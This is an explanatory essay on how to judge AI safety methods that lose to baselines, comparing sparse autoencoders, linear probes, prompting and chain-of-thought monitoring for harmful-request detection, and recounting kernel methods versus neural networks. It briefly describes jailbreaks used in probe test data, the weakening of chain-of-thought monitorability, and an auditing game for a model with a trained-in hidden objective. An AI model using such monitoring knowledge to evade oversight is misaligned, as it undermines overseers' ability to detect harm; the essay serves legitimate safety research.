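# Judging new AI safety methods that lose to established baselines

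## The methods, the baselines and the problem

Much of AI safety research consists of building methods to find out whether an AI system is doing something dangerous, and to change the system so that it stops. Researchers usually compare a new method with a simple one already in use, and the simple one often wins. Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement of research strategy from Google DeepMind, warn that researchers easily get excited about something complicated and then lose to the standard approach. Supporters of a losing method tend to answer that it is at an early stage and will gain more than the simple method from extra data, larger models or further research.

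Suppose a laboratory offers a chatbot to the public and wants to catch requests for help with breaking into computer networks. Its engineers train a simple classifier, a program that sorts requests into harmful and harmless, on 1,000 hand-labelled requests. It gets 10 of every 100 new requests wrong. A research team builds a more elaborate detector, which gets 24 of every 100 wrong after training on the same 1,000 requests. The engineers then collect 10,000 labelled requests and train both again. The simple classifier now gets 9 of every 100 wrong, and the elaborate detector gets 12 wrong.

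The figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that supporters of new methods usually describe. The laboratory could put the new detector into service, pay for more work on it, or drop it. Nobody would replace the simple classifier with it now, because it makes 12 errors to the classifier's 9. It is much less clear whether to fund it, because its error has halved while the classifier's has fallen by a tenth, and with another tenfold increase in data it might do better than the classifier.

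### Benchmarks, baselines and activations

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers and a rule for scoring. One example in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* is a set of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage that implies the answer. A typical benchmark for detectors of harmful requests is XSTest, which has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes it in detail. "How can I kill a Python process?" belongs with the safe requests because it is about programming, while "How can I kill a person?" belongs with the unsafe ones. A detector that only looks for the word "kill" will do badly because XSTest's designers put the same alarming words into both groups.

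Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold the operator sets for raising an alarm, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. For the same reason, a good AUROC doesn't determine how many false alarms a detector will raise in use.

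A baseline is the established or simplest method that researchers compare a new method with on the same task. Google says a baseline sets the minimum performance that a new model must reach to be useful. The same method can be the baseline in one comparison and the method being judged in another. Tsatsos, for instance, insists on comparing any classifier that uses a model's internal numbers with an even simpler one that uses only the words of the request.

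Those internal numbers are called activations. The systems discussed here are mostly language models, neural networks that have learned from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network turns its input into an output through a series of steps, each of which transforms its activations. Developers design the training process, and training produces the steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). One of these numbers rarely stands for a single idea, and many respond to several unrelated things, so nobody can simply look up the one for "harmful".

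Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its internals, such as activations, which outsiders often can't access. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat the two kinds as complementary. Black-box tests are fast and need few resources, but when they detect a failure, they don't show what inside the model caused it.

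### The established methods

The simple classifier in the opening case could well be a linear probe. To build one, a researcher picks a layer of the model, records its activations for a few hundred labelled examples, and fits a classifier with one weight for each activation. The score for a new request is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, plus a constant. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations in its ordinary work, which leaves only the probe's own arithmetic. Google DeepMind now uses probes against misuse of Gemini, its main language model.

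Prompting needs no access to activations. A developer can write safety instructions for the model, question it about what it is doing, or ask a second language model to judge the user's request against a description of what to look for. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calls this second model a "text monitor". Such a monitor is easy to set up and can handle a wide range of requests, but Kramár and colleagues estimate that using one as capable as the first model to check every conversation could double the cost of the service.

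Current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, mainly because this improves the answers. This text, the chain of thought, gives an overseer something more to inspect. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) defines chain-of-thought monitoring as one language model inspecting the reasoning of another and flagging what it finds. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for it to work. The model must need written reasoning for hard tasks, and must write it in language that people can follow. The text must match the computation the model performed. The monitor must catch the harmful cases, and must catch more of them than it would by watching only the model's actions.

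Training on human feedback changes the model, whereas the methods above mostly observe it. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one in each pair. Engineers train a second network to predict those choices, then adjust the original model over many rounds to give answers that the second network scores highly. Barez and colleagues class such safety training as black-box because it neither inspects nor manipulates activations, although it alters the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. Its obvious weak point is that the people comparing answers must be able to tell which is better.

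### The new methods

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a property named in advance. It is a small network with two halves. The first turns a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the second is trained to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training penalises inaccurate rebuilding and large or numerous nonzero entries. Each position in the list is called a "feature", and researchers work out what it stands for by collecting the passages of text that activate it.

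For a layer with 4,096 activations, an SAE eight times as wide has 32,768 features. In one common design, the settings that Barez and colleagues report would leave between 32 and 150 of them active at a time. To build a detector, a researcher can then pick out the few features that track harmful intent and classify requests using only those. Sharkey and colleagues place SAEs and probing in different research programmes. They class work with SAEs as reverse engineering, in which researchers take a network apart and then ask what the parts do. In probing, researchers start with a human concept and look for a part of the network that matches it.

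An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. Researchers usually start from a copy of the model under study. They add the recorded activations to the oracle's own at marked positions in its prompt, next to a question such as whether the original text expresses a positive sentiment. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic describe training tasks that include answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text just before or after the point where an activation came from. The prediction task needs no human labels, so its training set can be very large.

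A new probe has to be trained for each new property, whereas an oracle, if it works as intended, needs only a new question. The researchers at Anthropic also argue that oracles improve just by training on more, and more varied, data. This makes the activation oracle the closest real counterpart, among the methods described here, to the elaborate detector in the opening case.

Debate is meant to address the weak point of human feedback. It is a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. Two AI systems, each trained to win, argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Proponents hope that exposing a flaw in a false argument is easier than hiding it, so that a judge who could not have answered the question alone still reaches the right answer. The natural baselines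 therefore differ from those for an SAE. They are a judge who decides alone and a judge who takes advice from a single AI system.

### Three things that "it loses" can mean

The mildest reading of a loss is that the new method is currently worse than the baseline at equal cost. Cost includes labelled data, training, engineers' time and the expense of each use, which varies enormously between methods. An activation oracle has to generate several tokens to answer one question, and each token requires another pass through a language model. Anthropic acknowledges that this takes more computation than producing the activation. A linear probe computes one weighted sum. On a fixed budget, an oracle could therefore lose because it is expensive rather than because its answers are poor. Kramár and colleagues separate these explanations by plotting each detector's error against its running cost, which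 shows whether a cheaper detector is also less accurate.

A critic may be making a stronger claim, that no version of the new method that anybody can build today matches the baseline, however much they spend. One test of one configuration cannot establish this. The critic has to test the best available version, with the tuning and training data its supporters would choose, and prepare the baseline just as carefully.

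The strongest claim is that the new method is worse at every scale that matters, including amounts of data, computing power and model size that nobody has tried yet. A method that would win only with more labelled examples than anyone will ever collect has lost for practical purposes, so the claim leaves out such scales. In the opening case, the elaborate detector loses at equal cost, and if only 10,000 labelled requests exist, it also loses however much is spent. This doesn't show whether it would lose with a million.

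The case can be drawn as a graph, with the number of labelled requests on the horizontal axis, where each step is a tenfold increase, and errors per 100 requests on the vertical axis. The simple classifier's curve starts low and is nearly flat, going from 10 to 9 and then to about 8 if the trend holds. The new detector's curve starts high and drops steeply, from 24 to 12 to 6. If both curves continue at these rates, they cross at about 31,000 labelled requests, where both methods make between 8 and 9 errors per 100, and beyond that point the new detector is better.

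However, only the first two points on each curve are measurements, and the rest is extrapolation. The steep curve may flatten. If the new detector makes at least 10 errors per 100 no matter how much data it has, its curve never meets the other one. Two points are not enough to show whether a curve will keep falling or is about to level off, so researchers who fit scaling laws (formulas that relate performance to a resource) want measurements at many sizes.

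The baseline's curve can also turn upwards when the horizontal axis is the size or capability of the supervised model. Chain-of-thought monitoring is an example. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that overseers could monitor the model's reasoning substantially less well than that of earlier models. A new method that loses to this baseline on older models may therefore still beat it on newer ones.

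### Using a method and pursuing it

Whether to use a method and whether to pursue it both depend on these comparisons, but the two decisions require different evidence. Using a method means relying on it now, for instance to block harmful requests or to support a claim that a model is safe to release. Pursuing a method means continuing to research it. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish between accepting a theory and thinking it worth working on.

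The decision to use a detector should depend almost entirely on how well it performs now, because its potential to improve doesn't help the people harmed by an attack it misses. A method can still be worth using without beating the baseline if it costs less to run or fails on different cases. Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade in which a probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model, so neither detector has to be better on every case.

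Whether to pursue a method depends on what more research could add, how likely that is, and what else the researchers could be doing. A poor score today still counts against the method, since current performance is some guide to later performance, but it is one piece of evidence among several. Funding a dead end wastes researchers' time and computing power, whereas relying on a weak detector lets attacks through. It would therefore be consistent for the laboratory in the opening case to keep using the simple classifier and pay for a test of the new detector on 100,000 requests.

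A team can also keep using a method while giving research on it a lower priority. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, announced that they were doing this with fundamental research on SAEs. They expected SAEs to stay useful for some jobs, such as tracking down unexplained behaviour in a model, but no longer expected them to transform the field. They said it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones, and they did not claim to know that the faults of SAEs were permanent.

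## What a loss shows, tested on sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research partly because SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in an experiment. Other teams ran comparisons on different tasks at about the same time, and SAEs lost most of those too. Few people dispute the scores, but people disagree about whether they count against the particular SAEs tested, SAEs in general, or something broader.

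### Why researchers expected SAEs to win

A linear probe can use every activation in a layer, so it can learn anything that separates the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, including accidental differences between the two sets. Smith and colleagues found one such difference in an early version of their own data. The harmless set contained questions, but the harmful examples were all instructions. A probe trained on that data could score well partly by detecting question marks, and might then miss a harmful question. An out-of-distribution test can expose a spurious correlation like this, but an ordinary test doesn't, because its examples come from the same collection and have the same flaw.

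SAEs seemed to offer some protection against learning accidental patterns in the training data. Suppose harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and an SAE has a feature for each. A classifier that uses only those features (an SAE probe) has much less room to learn such patterns. Smith and colleagues expected this probe to do worse than the linear probe on familiar data but thought it might do better on unfamiliar data.

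The argument for SAE probes assumes that SAE features correspond to concepts the model uses, and that a classifier limited to a few of these concepts generalises better than one that can use everything. An SAE probe can lose if either assumption is false, and much of the later dispute is about which one is.

### Detecting harmful intent at Google DeepMind

The DeepMind team took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google. The 4,046 training prompts combined dangerous requests from one public collection with everyday instructions from another. The researchers then made both kinds harder to recognise. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests. A jailbreak is text meant to get round the model's safety training, such as an instruction to play a character in a television show. They also wrapped alarming text in innocent tasks, for instance by asking how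 many words it contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks not found in the training data.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training set, 1.0 on new prompts of the same kind and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. A single-feature SAE probe could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse out of distribution. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite pattern.

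The researchers had reason to suspect their SAEs, which were trained on ordinary text rather than chatbot conversations. Training them further on conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on conversations worked about as well, and adding the probes' own prompts to the SAEs' training data made no clear difference.

The team also trained an ordinary linear probe on activations that an SAE had rebuilt, imperfectly, from its features. This probe could use everything the SAE had kept, with no limit on the number of features. On new prompts of the familiar kind, its AUROC was only about 0.002 below that of the probe on the original activations. Out of distribution, it was 0.048 below, or 0.039 with the SAEs whose training data included conversations. The SAEs had discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

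The test disadvantaged SAEs in two ways. First, the linear probe scored 0.999, leaving almost no room for improvement, so the experiment could show whether SAEs came close but not whether they had an advantage. Second, the team had found the question-mark problem by inspecting SAE features, and fixed it before training the final detectors. The linear probe might have generalised less well without this help from the SAEs.

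Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the loss. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle with only 20 features. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts in a blurred form, or missed some. They may also have features for spurious patterns that are as clean as those for the real ones, so using few features gives no protection against the spurious patterns. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true. Better training could fix blurred or missing concepts, but it wouldn't help if harmful intent doesn't reduce to a few simple concepts.

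The researchers called the result disheartening but said that it alone would not have changed their direction. They were also influenced by failures others had reported on related tasks and by how narrow the successes were. One of the clearest successes was stopping a model from writing regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. This concept is so simple that an SAE probably captures it easily.

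### A survey of 113 tasks

SAEs might just happen to be poorly suited to detecting harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected a much broader set of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one statement follows from another.

They asked whether SAEs add anything to the tools a practitioner already has. For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, picked the one that did best on validation data, and measured its AUROC on separate test data. Then they repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the candidates. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test, with each method as an arrow. Choosing the probe on validation data also guards against lucky results, because someone who trains many SAE probes and reports the one with the best test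 score is likely to find a winner by chance.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected little from SAEs under such easy conditions and more where a linear probe has trouble learning, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance under any of these conditions. On eight further test sets, altered in ways such as translation, linear probes generalised better than SAE probes overall.

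An SAE probe can fail because a relevant feature is too narrow. In one of the translated tasks, detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. It responded to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing features that a language model judged irrelevant to the task. This raised the out-of-distribution AUROC on two tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the gains were much smaller than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data, so spurious features explain only a small part of the problem.

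SAEs did have some success with bad labels. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, about a quarter of the labels differed from those given by a panel of three language models. On those sentences, a single SAE feature matched the panel's labels considerably more often than a linear probe trained on the original labels did.

The researchers also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. This gives some reason to doubt that ordinary refinement will let SAEs catch up, although fourteen months is a short time to judge by.

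### Steering, where the ranking changes

Researchers also want to use features to change what a model does. In steering, they alter its activations while it generates text so that a chosen concept appears. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts in each of four layers, two from each of two Gemma models. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 separately for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

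| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest white-box methods. It subtracts the model's average activations on examples without a concept from its average activations on examples with it, and uses the resulting direction to detect or add the concept. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights to change the model's behaviour.

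The SAE's detection score of 0.695 is poor mostly because the wrong features were chosen. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from descriptions that a language model had written for the SAE's features, and some of those descriptions were poor. When they used 144 labelled examples to choose the feature instead, the same SAE scored 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914, so this task is a weak test of whether looking inside a model helps.

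The linear probe was nearly the best detector, but it was worse than the SAE at steering. A method that loses on one task may therefore win on another, even when both use the same activations. But the probe and the SAE were both far behind prompting, which means telling the model to include the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, answered part of this criticism. They matched SAE features to the tags users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches for each site. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though it was still worse than prompting.

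The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier study and did not run LoRA on their new concepts, which seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. They also tested only concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched feature. Their result is good evidence that the earlier study underrated what SAE features can do, but it doesn't show that an SAE will have a usable feature for whatever concept an engineer needs.

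### Known features and random baselines

None of these studies could check whether an SAE had found the right features, because nobody knows what the right features of a language model are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by making artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and produced each set of activations by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

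In the more realistic version, where a few features are common and most are rare, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered a fairly good result. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, so the often-cited 9% doesn't apply to every SAE. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. Those three included Matryoshka, which Smith and colleagues had singled out as an optimistic sign.

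Korznikov and colleagues built handicapped SAEs for real language models. They fixed part of each one at random values, or let it move only slightly from a random starting point, and trained the rest as usual. If the usual tests detect meaningful features, fully trained SAEs should score much higher. At identifying a concept from a single feature, the best handicapped SAE scored 0.69, against 0.72 for the fully trained one. When a language model was used to predict from a feature's description which texts would activate it, the handicapped SAE scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90. On a test of editing one fact without disturbing others, the handicapped SAE scored slightly higher, 0.73 to 0.72.

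The comparisons covered several kinds of handicap and three layers, two from a Gemma model and one from a Llama model. The trained SAEs beat the handicapped ones by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on the single-feature test and in 20 of 30 on fact editing. But the margins are small, so a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests and explicitly do not reject SAEs. This offers supporters little reassurance, because much of the evidence that SAEs were improving came from the same tests.

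### What Marks and Nanda disagreed about

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought that the DeepMind team had blamed the wrong thing. In a public debate with Neel Nanda, who leads the team, he argued that even if SAEs split activations perfectly into understandable features, with nothing missing, probes on a few of those features might still not generalise much better than ordinary linear probes. He thought the experiment had tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. He saw no strong reason to have believed that idea, and it might be false however good SAEs become.

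A reader in the same discussion as Marks argued that SAE features can't contain information the activations lack, because they are computed from the activations, and that a linear probe trained on clean labels is already close to the ideal tool for finding the concept behind those labels. The reader added that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the labelers', in which case an SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would score worse for it. The reader suggested testing instead how well each method predicts whether the model will refuse a request.

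Nanda replied to Marks that this experiment was only one of the reasons he had changed his mind. Several attempts to use SAEs had failed, SAEs had turned out to have many faults, and the successes felt niche or contrived. He said that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them. He would have been content with an SAE that came close to the linear probe, but a large gap between them suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

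Marks is right that a perfect SAE might not have won, but his argument doesn't explain the whole loss. A perfect SAE would reconstruct the activations exactly, so a linear probe on the reconstructed activations would do as well as one on the originals. In the DeepMind study, the probe on the reconstructed activations did worse by about 0.04 to 0.05 out of distribution. That gap has nothing to do with whether classifiers should use few concepts, so the evidence supports Nanda on this point.

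His appeal to the number of failures needs some care because the failures are not independent. Most of the studies described here used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma models, so a fault in those SAEs could have caused several of the losses. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model with SAEs from a different team, so a fault specific to Gemma Scope is a less likely explanation for their results.

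### Four things a loss can count against

The least damaging possible explanation for a loss is a bad implementation. The clearest example is in *AxBench*, where the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the feature was chosen using labelled examples instead of written descriptions. Further training on conversations also helped at DeepMind, but it closed only half the gap. A loss of this kind is weak evidence about whether to pursue SAEs, and somebody should fix the fault and rerun the test.

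A critic who blames the method itself needs to show that different versions fail for a common reason. Eight SAE designs made no significant progress on 113 tasks, and SAEs tend to learn common features and miss rare ones. Both findings are some evidence of a common reason. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing typical activations accurately, and a rare feature contributes little to that. This could be a serious obstacle in safety work, where the behaviour of interest is often rare.

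Even here, it matters which part of the method is at fault. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a toy example with three hidden variables. The training data paired the first variable with the second and the second with the third, while the test paired the first with the third. SAEs failed on the new pair even when their training included the correct values of the variables. Sparse coding, an older technique that runs a new search on each input for the few features that best explain it, recovered all three. An SAE replaces that search with one quick, fixed calculation. If the toy example is a good guide, that shortcut is at fault rather than the idea of describing activations with a few features.

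A loss can also be evidence against the hypothesis behind the test, and Marks believed this had happened. The existing results aren't enough to tell whether Marks was right. The "living room" feature failed on French because it was tied to an English phrase, so that experiment didn't test a classifier built on the right concept. A proper test would need a model whose true features are known, and Kantamneni and colleagues suggest small models trained on board games. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives some reason to keep considering the hypothesis. It also reports that linear probes fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has activations.

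Finally, a loss may show that the task didn't need interpretability. Marks counted a linear probe as a non-interpretability baseline when people use it only to classify and learn nothing from the direction it finds. He argued that when an SAE loses to such a probe, we should lower our estimate of how much we need interpretability as a whole. Nanda still counted the loss against SAEs, because detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and a tool meant to be practical should help with it.

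Both can be right, since Nanda is discussing which detector to use and Marks is discussing what to conclude about the research. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, a follow-up to the debate, Marks proposes that standard machine learning is better for any problem that is easy to detect from behaviour. Harmful prompts with thousands of labelled examples fit that description fairly well. A method's loss on those prompts is much weaker evidence about its ability to discover concepts that nobody has thought to label.

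### Conditions for a fair comparison

The new method and the baseline need equal tuning, and researchers can neglect either one. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that combined evidence from every token of a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes of this kind with linear probes that used only the last token, the SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they improved the baseline so that it could also use every token, the share fell to 8.7%. Without that last comparison, the earlier rise would have looked like real progress. DeepMind's extra training of its SAEs on conversations is an example of tuning the new method.

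A fair comparison must also account for how each method uses labels. An SAE learns its features without them, but someone still has to choose which feature to use. It's unfair to choose that feature from a machine-written description while the baseline learns from 144 labelled examples. It is equally misleading to call an SAE detector "unsupervised" if its features were chosen using labels.

Each method should also be tested on its best layer, chosen separately for each task using validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main tests on layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A concept might be spread over many SAE features in that layer but concentrated in a few in another. The spread would hurt an SAE probe with 16 features more than a linear probe, which can combine weak evidence from thousands of activations. Choosing layers separately may not change the result much,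 but that can't be known without trying it.

The cost of an SAE includes training it. Google DeepMind reported that Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the computing power used for GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Wu and colleagues used a language model to generate training examples for less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for one concept cost under a cent, and those for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. An SAE is easier to justify at its higher cost when many people reuse it, or when nobody can list the concepts in advance. For a laboratory that wants one detector, a probe is far cheaper.

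The condition researchers most often miss is a strong enough baseline, because a good one may not occur to anybody until after publication. Marks and his co-workers used SAE features to correct a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. Removing the features related to gender made the classifier less biased. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes the simpler remedy of deleting the gendered words before training. In one run on a different model, this gave 92.7% accuracy, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on unbiased data. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and became less confident that his technique would work on harder ones. He still thought the technique promising where no list of words captures the unwanted concept.

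Something similar happened with an auditing game that Marks and others published in 2025, in which investigators tried to discover an objective that researchers had trained into a model. SAEs had looked impressive at this, but semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording and needs no access to activations, turned out to be a good baseline too. Marks concluded that understanding the training data without interpretability was easier than he had realised. His standard in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* would rule out such surprises, because it requires solving a problem, even a toy one, that nobody can solve by other means.

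## How neural networks overtook kernel methods, and what the analogy supports

Few new interpretability methods have solved a problem that other methods can't, and their supporters often answer this criticism by pointing to the history of neural networks. In the 1990s and 2000s, many machine learning researchers preferred kernel methods, which gave good results and had better theory behind them. Neural networks later overtook kernel methods, and all the leading AI systems are now neural networks. Anyone who abandoned neural networks in 2000 because of their poor standing made a big mistake. This story is broadly true, but the two approaches' scores in those years were much closer than people tend to remember, which affects what we can conclude from it.

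### How a kernel method works

A kernel method classifies a new example by measuring how similar it is to each training example. Suppose an engineer wants to separate handwritten 3s from other digits and has n training images of 28 by 28 pixels. She first chooses a similarity function, the kernel, which turns any two images into one number. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2s²)

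Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two lists of 784 pixel values, and s controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical images have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity of almost 0.

Next she computes the similarity between every pair of training images, which fills a table with n rows and n columns. Finally she gives each training image a weight. The score for a new image x is:

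f(x) = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

The training images are x₁ to xₙ, their weights are α₁ to αₙ, and b is a constant. A new image that closely resembles positively weighted 3s gets a high score. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) calls this template matching, with the training images as the templates.

To find the weights, she minimises the errors on the training images plus a penalty that discourages complicated solutions. If she uses squared errors and leaves out the constant, the weights are α = (H + λI)⁻¹y, where H is the table of similarities, y lists the correct answers (1 for a 3 and −1 for anything else), I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This kind of problem is convex, which means that the quantity she is minimising is shaped like a single bowl and every downhill path leads to the same lowest point. Two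 engineers with the same data and settings therefore get the same classifier.

The best-known kernel method is the support vector machine (SVM). *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) presented a way to find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Only the training examples nearest to the boundary, called support vectors, need nonzero weights. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the method to data that no boundary can separate without errors.

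SVMs also use a shortcut called the kernel trick. An engineer can multiply the matching pixels of two images, add up the results and square the total. The result equals a suitably weighted comparison of the images on every product of two pixels within each image. She doesn't have to compute any of these products, and a 784-pixel image has 307,720 of them.

### The cost of comparing every pair

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so a kernel method's table of every pair of images has 3.6 billion entries. A million examples need 10¹² entries, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. Solving for the weights by standard methods takes a number of steps proportional to n³, where n is the number of examples, so ten times as much data requires a thousand times as much computing. SVM programs can avoid storing the whole table by computing entries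 as they need them, but Bengio and LeCun noted in 2007 that most kernel algorithms still took time at least proportional to n².

Approximations reduce this cost. One of them, random features, appears in Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*. The engineer draws N lists of random numbers, w₁ to w_N. She multiplies each list with the pixels, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function g. She then trains only the weights a₁ to a_N in this formula:

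f(x) = a₁g(w₁·x) + a₂g(w₂·x) + … + a_N g(w_N·x)

With a million examples and 10,000 random features, the table has 10¹⁰ entries instead of 10¹², and a program can process it in batches without storing all of it. Other approximations compare each example with only a sample of the training set. By 2020 researchers had used one of these to train a kernel machine on a billion examples. The n² table is therefore an obstacle for exact kernel methods, but approximate ones can still be trained on large datasets.

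### What a neural network does differently

The formula for random features is also the formula for a simple neural network. In the random features method, the lists w₁ to w_N stay fixed, whereas training a network changes them along with the weights a₁ to a_N, so the network's features adapt to the task.

The drawback is that training is no longer convex. For example, a tiny network with two weights, w and a, might output w × a × x and be trained to make its output equal its input, x. Setting both weights to 1 or both to −1 works perfectly. Halfway between these solutions, both weights are 0, and the network outputs 0 whatever the input. In a convex problem, the halfway point between two best solutions would be equally good. The training error of a large network has many separate valleys, and the random starting weights help determine where training ends.

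Engineers train neural networks by backpropagation. The algorithm works backwards from the last layer, calculating how to adjust each layer's weights, and changes them only slightly in each round (Understanding AI, *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*). One pass through the data takes time proportional to the number of examples, and no step requires a table comparing every pair of examples.

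Many researchers distrusted neural networks because training could lead to several different outcomes, with no guarantee of finding the best one. LeCun, who had developed some of the most successful networks, made fun of this attitude in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* (2007), a talk at the field's main conference. He said the community was suffering from an "acute convexivitis epidemic". He also answered the complaint that only he could get his networks to work by pointing to code that a programmer named Mike O'Neill had posted online.

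### How far behind neural networks were

The two families developed partly in the same research group. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls comparing neural networks with kernel methods in Paris in 1989. In the 1990s she worked in Larry Jackel's group at Bell Labs, where her colleagues included Vapnik and Cortes as well as LeCun and Bengio.

In March 1995 Jackel and Vapnik made two bets, each for a dinner, with LeCun as witness. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a quantitative theory of why large neural networks work as well as they do. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use networks essentially like those of 1995. Each man lost his bet. Vapnik's wording left room for better networks, and neither bet was about whether neural networks or kernel methods would score higher. An online essay by darktonystark, in *Support Vector Machines*, nevertheless treats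 Vapnik's bet as a sign of how sure he was that neural networks were a dead end.

The best record of the scores comes from MNIST, because researchers on both sides used it for years. The table below combines published results up to 2007, most of them from comparisons by Bengio and LeCun and from *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003). A plain network does not use the layout of the pixels, so it would do equally well if every image's pixels were scrambled in the same way. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors at every position, so it responds similarly to a stroke wherever it appears.

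| Training images | SVM, % wrong | Plain network, % wrong | Convolutional network, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 1.1–1.4 | 1.5–1.6 | 0.6–0.95 |
| With shifted, rotated or slanted copies | 0.6 or 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6–0.8 |
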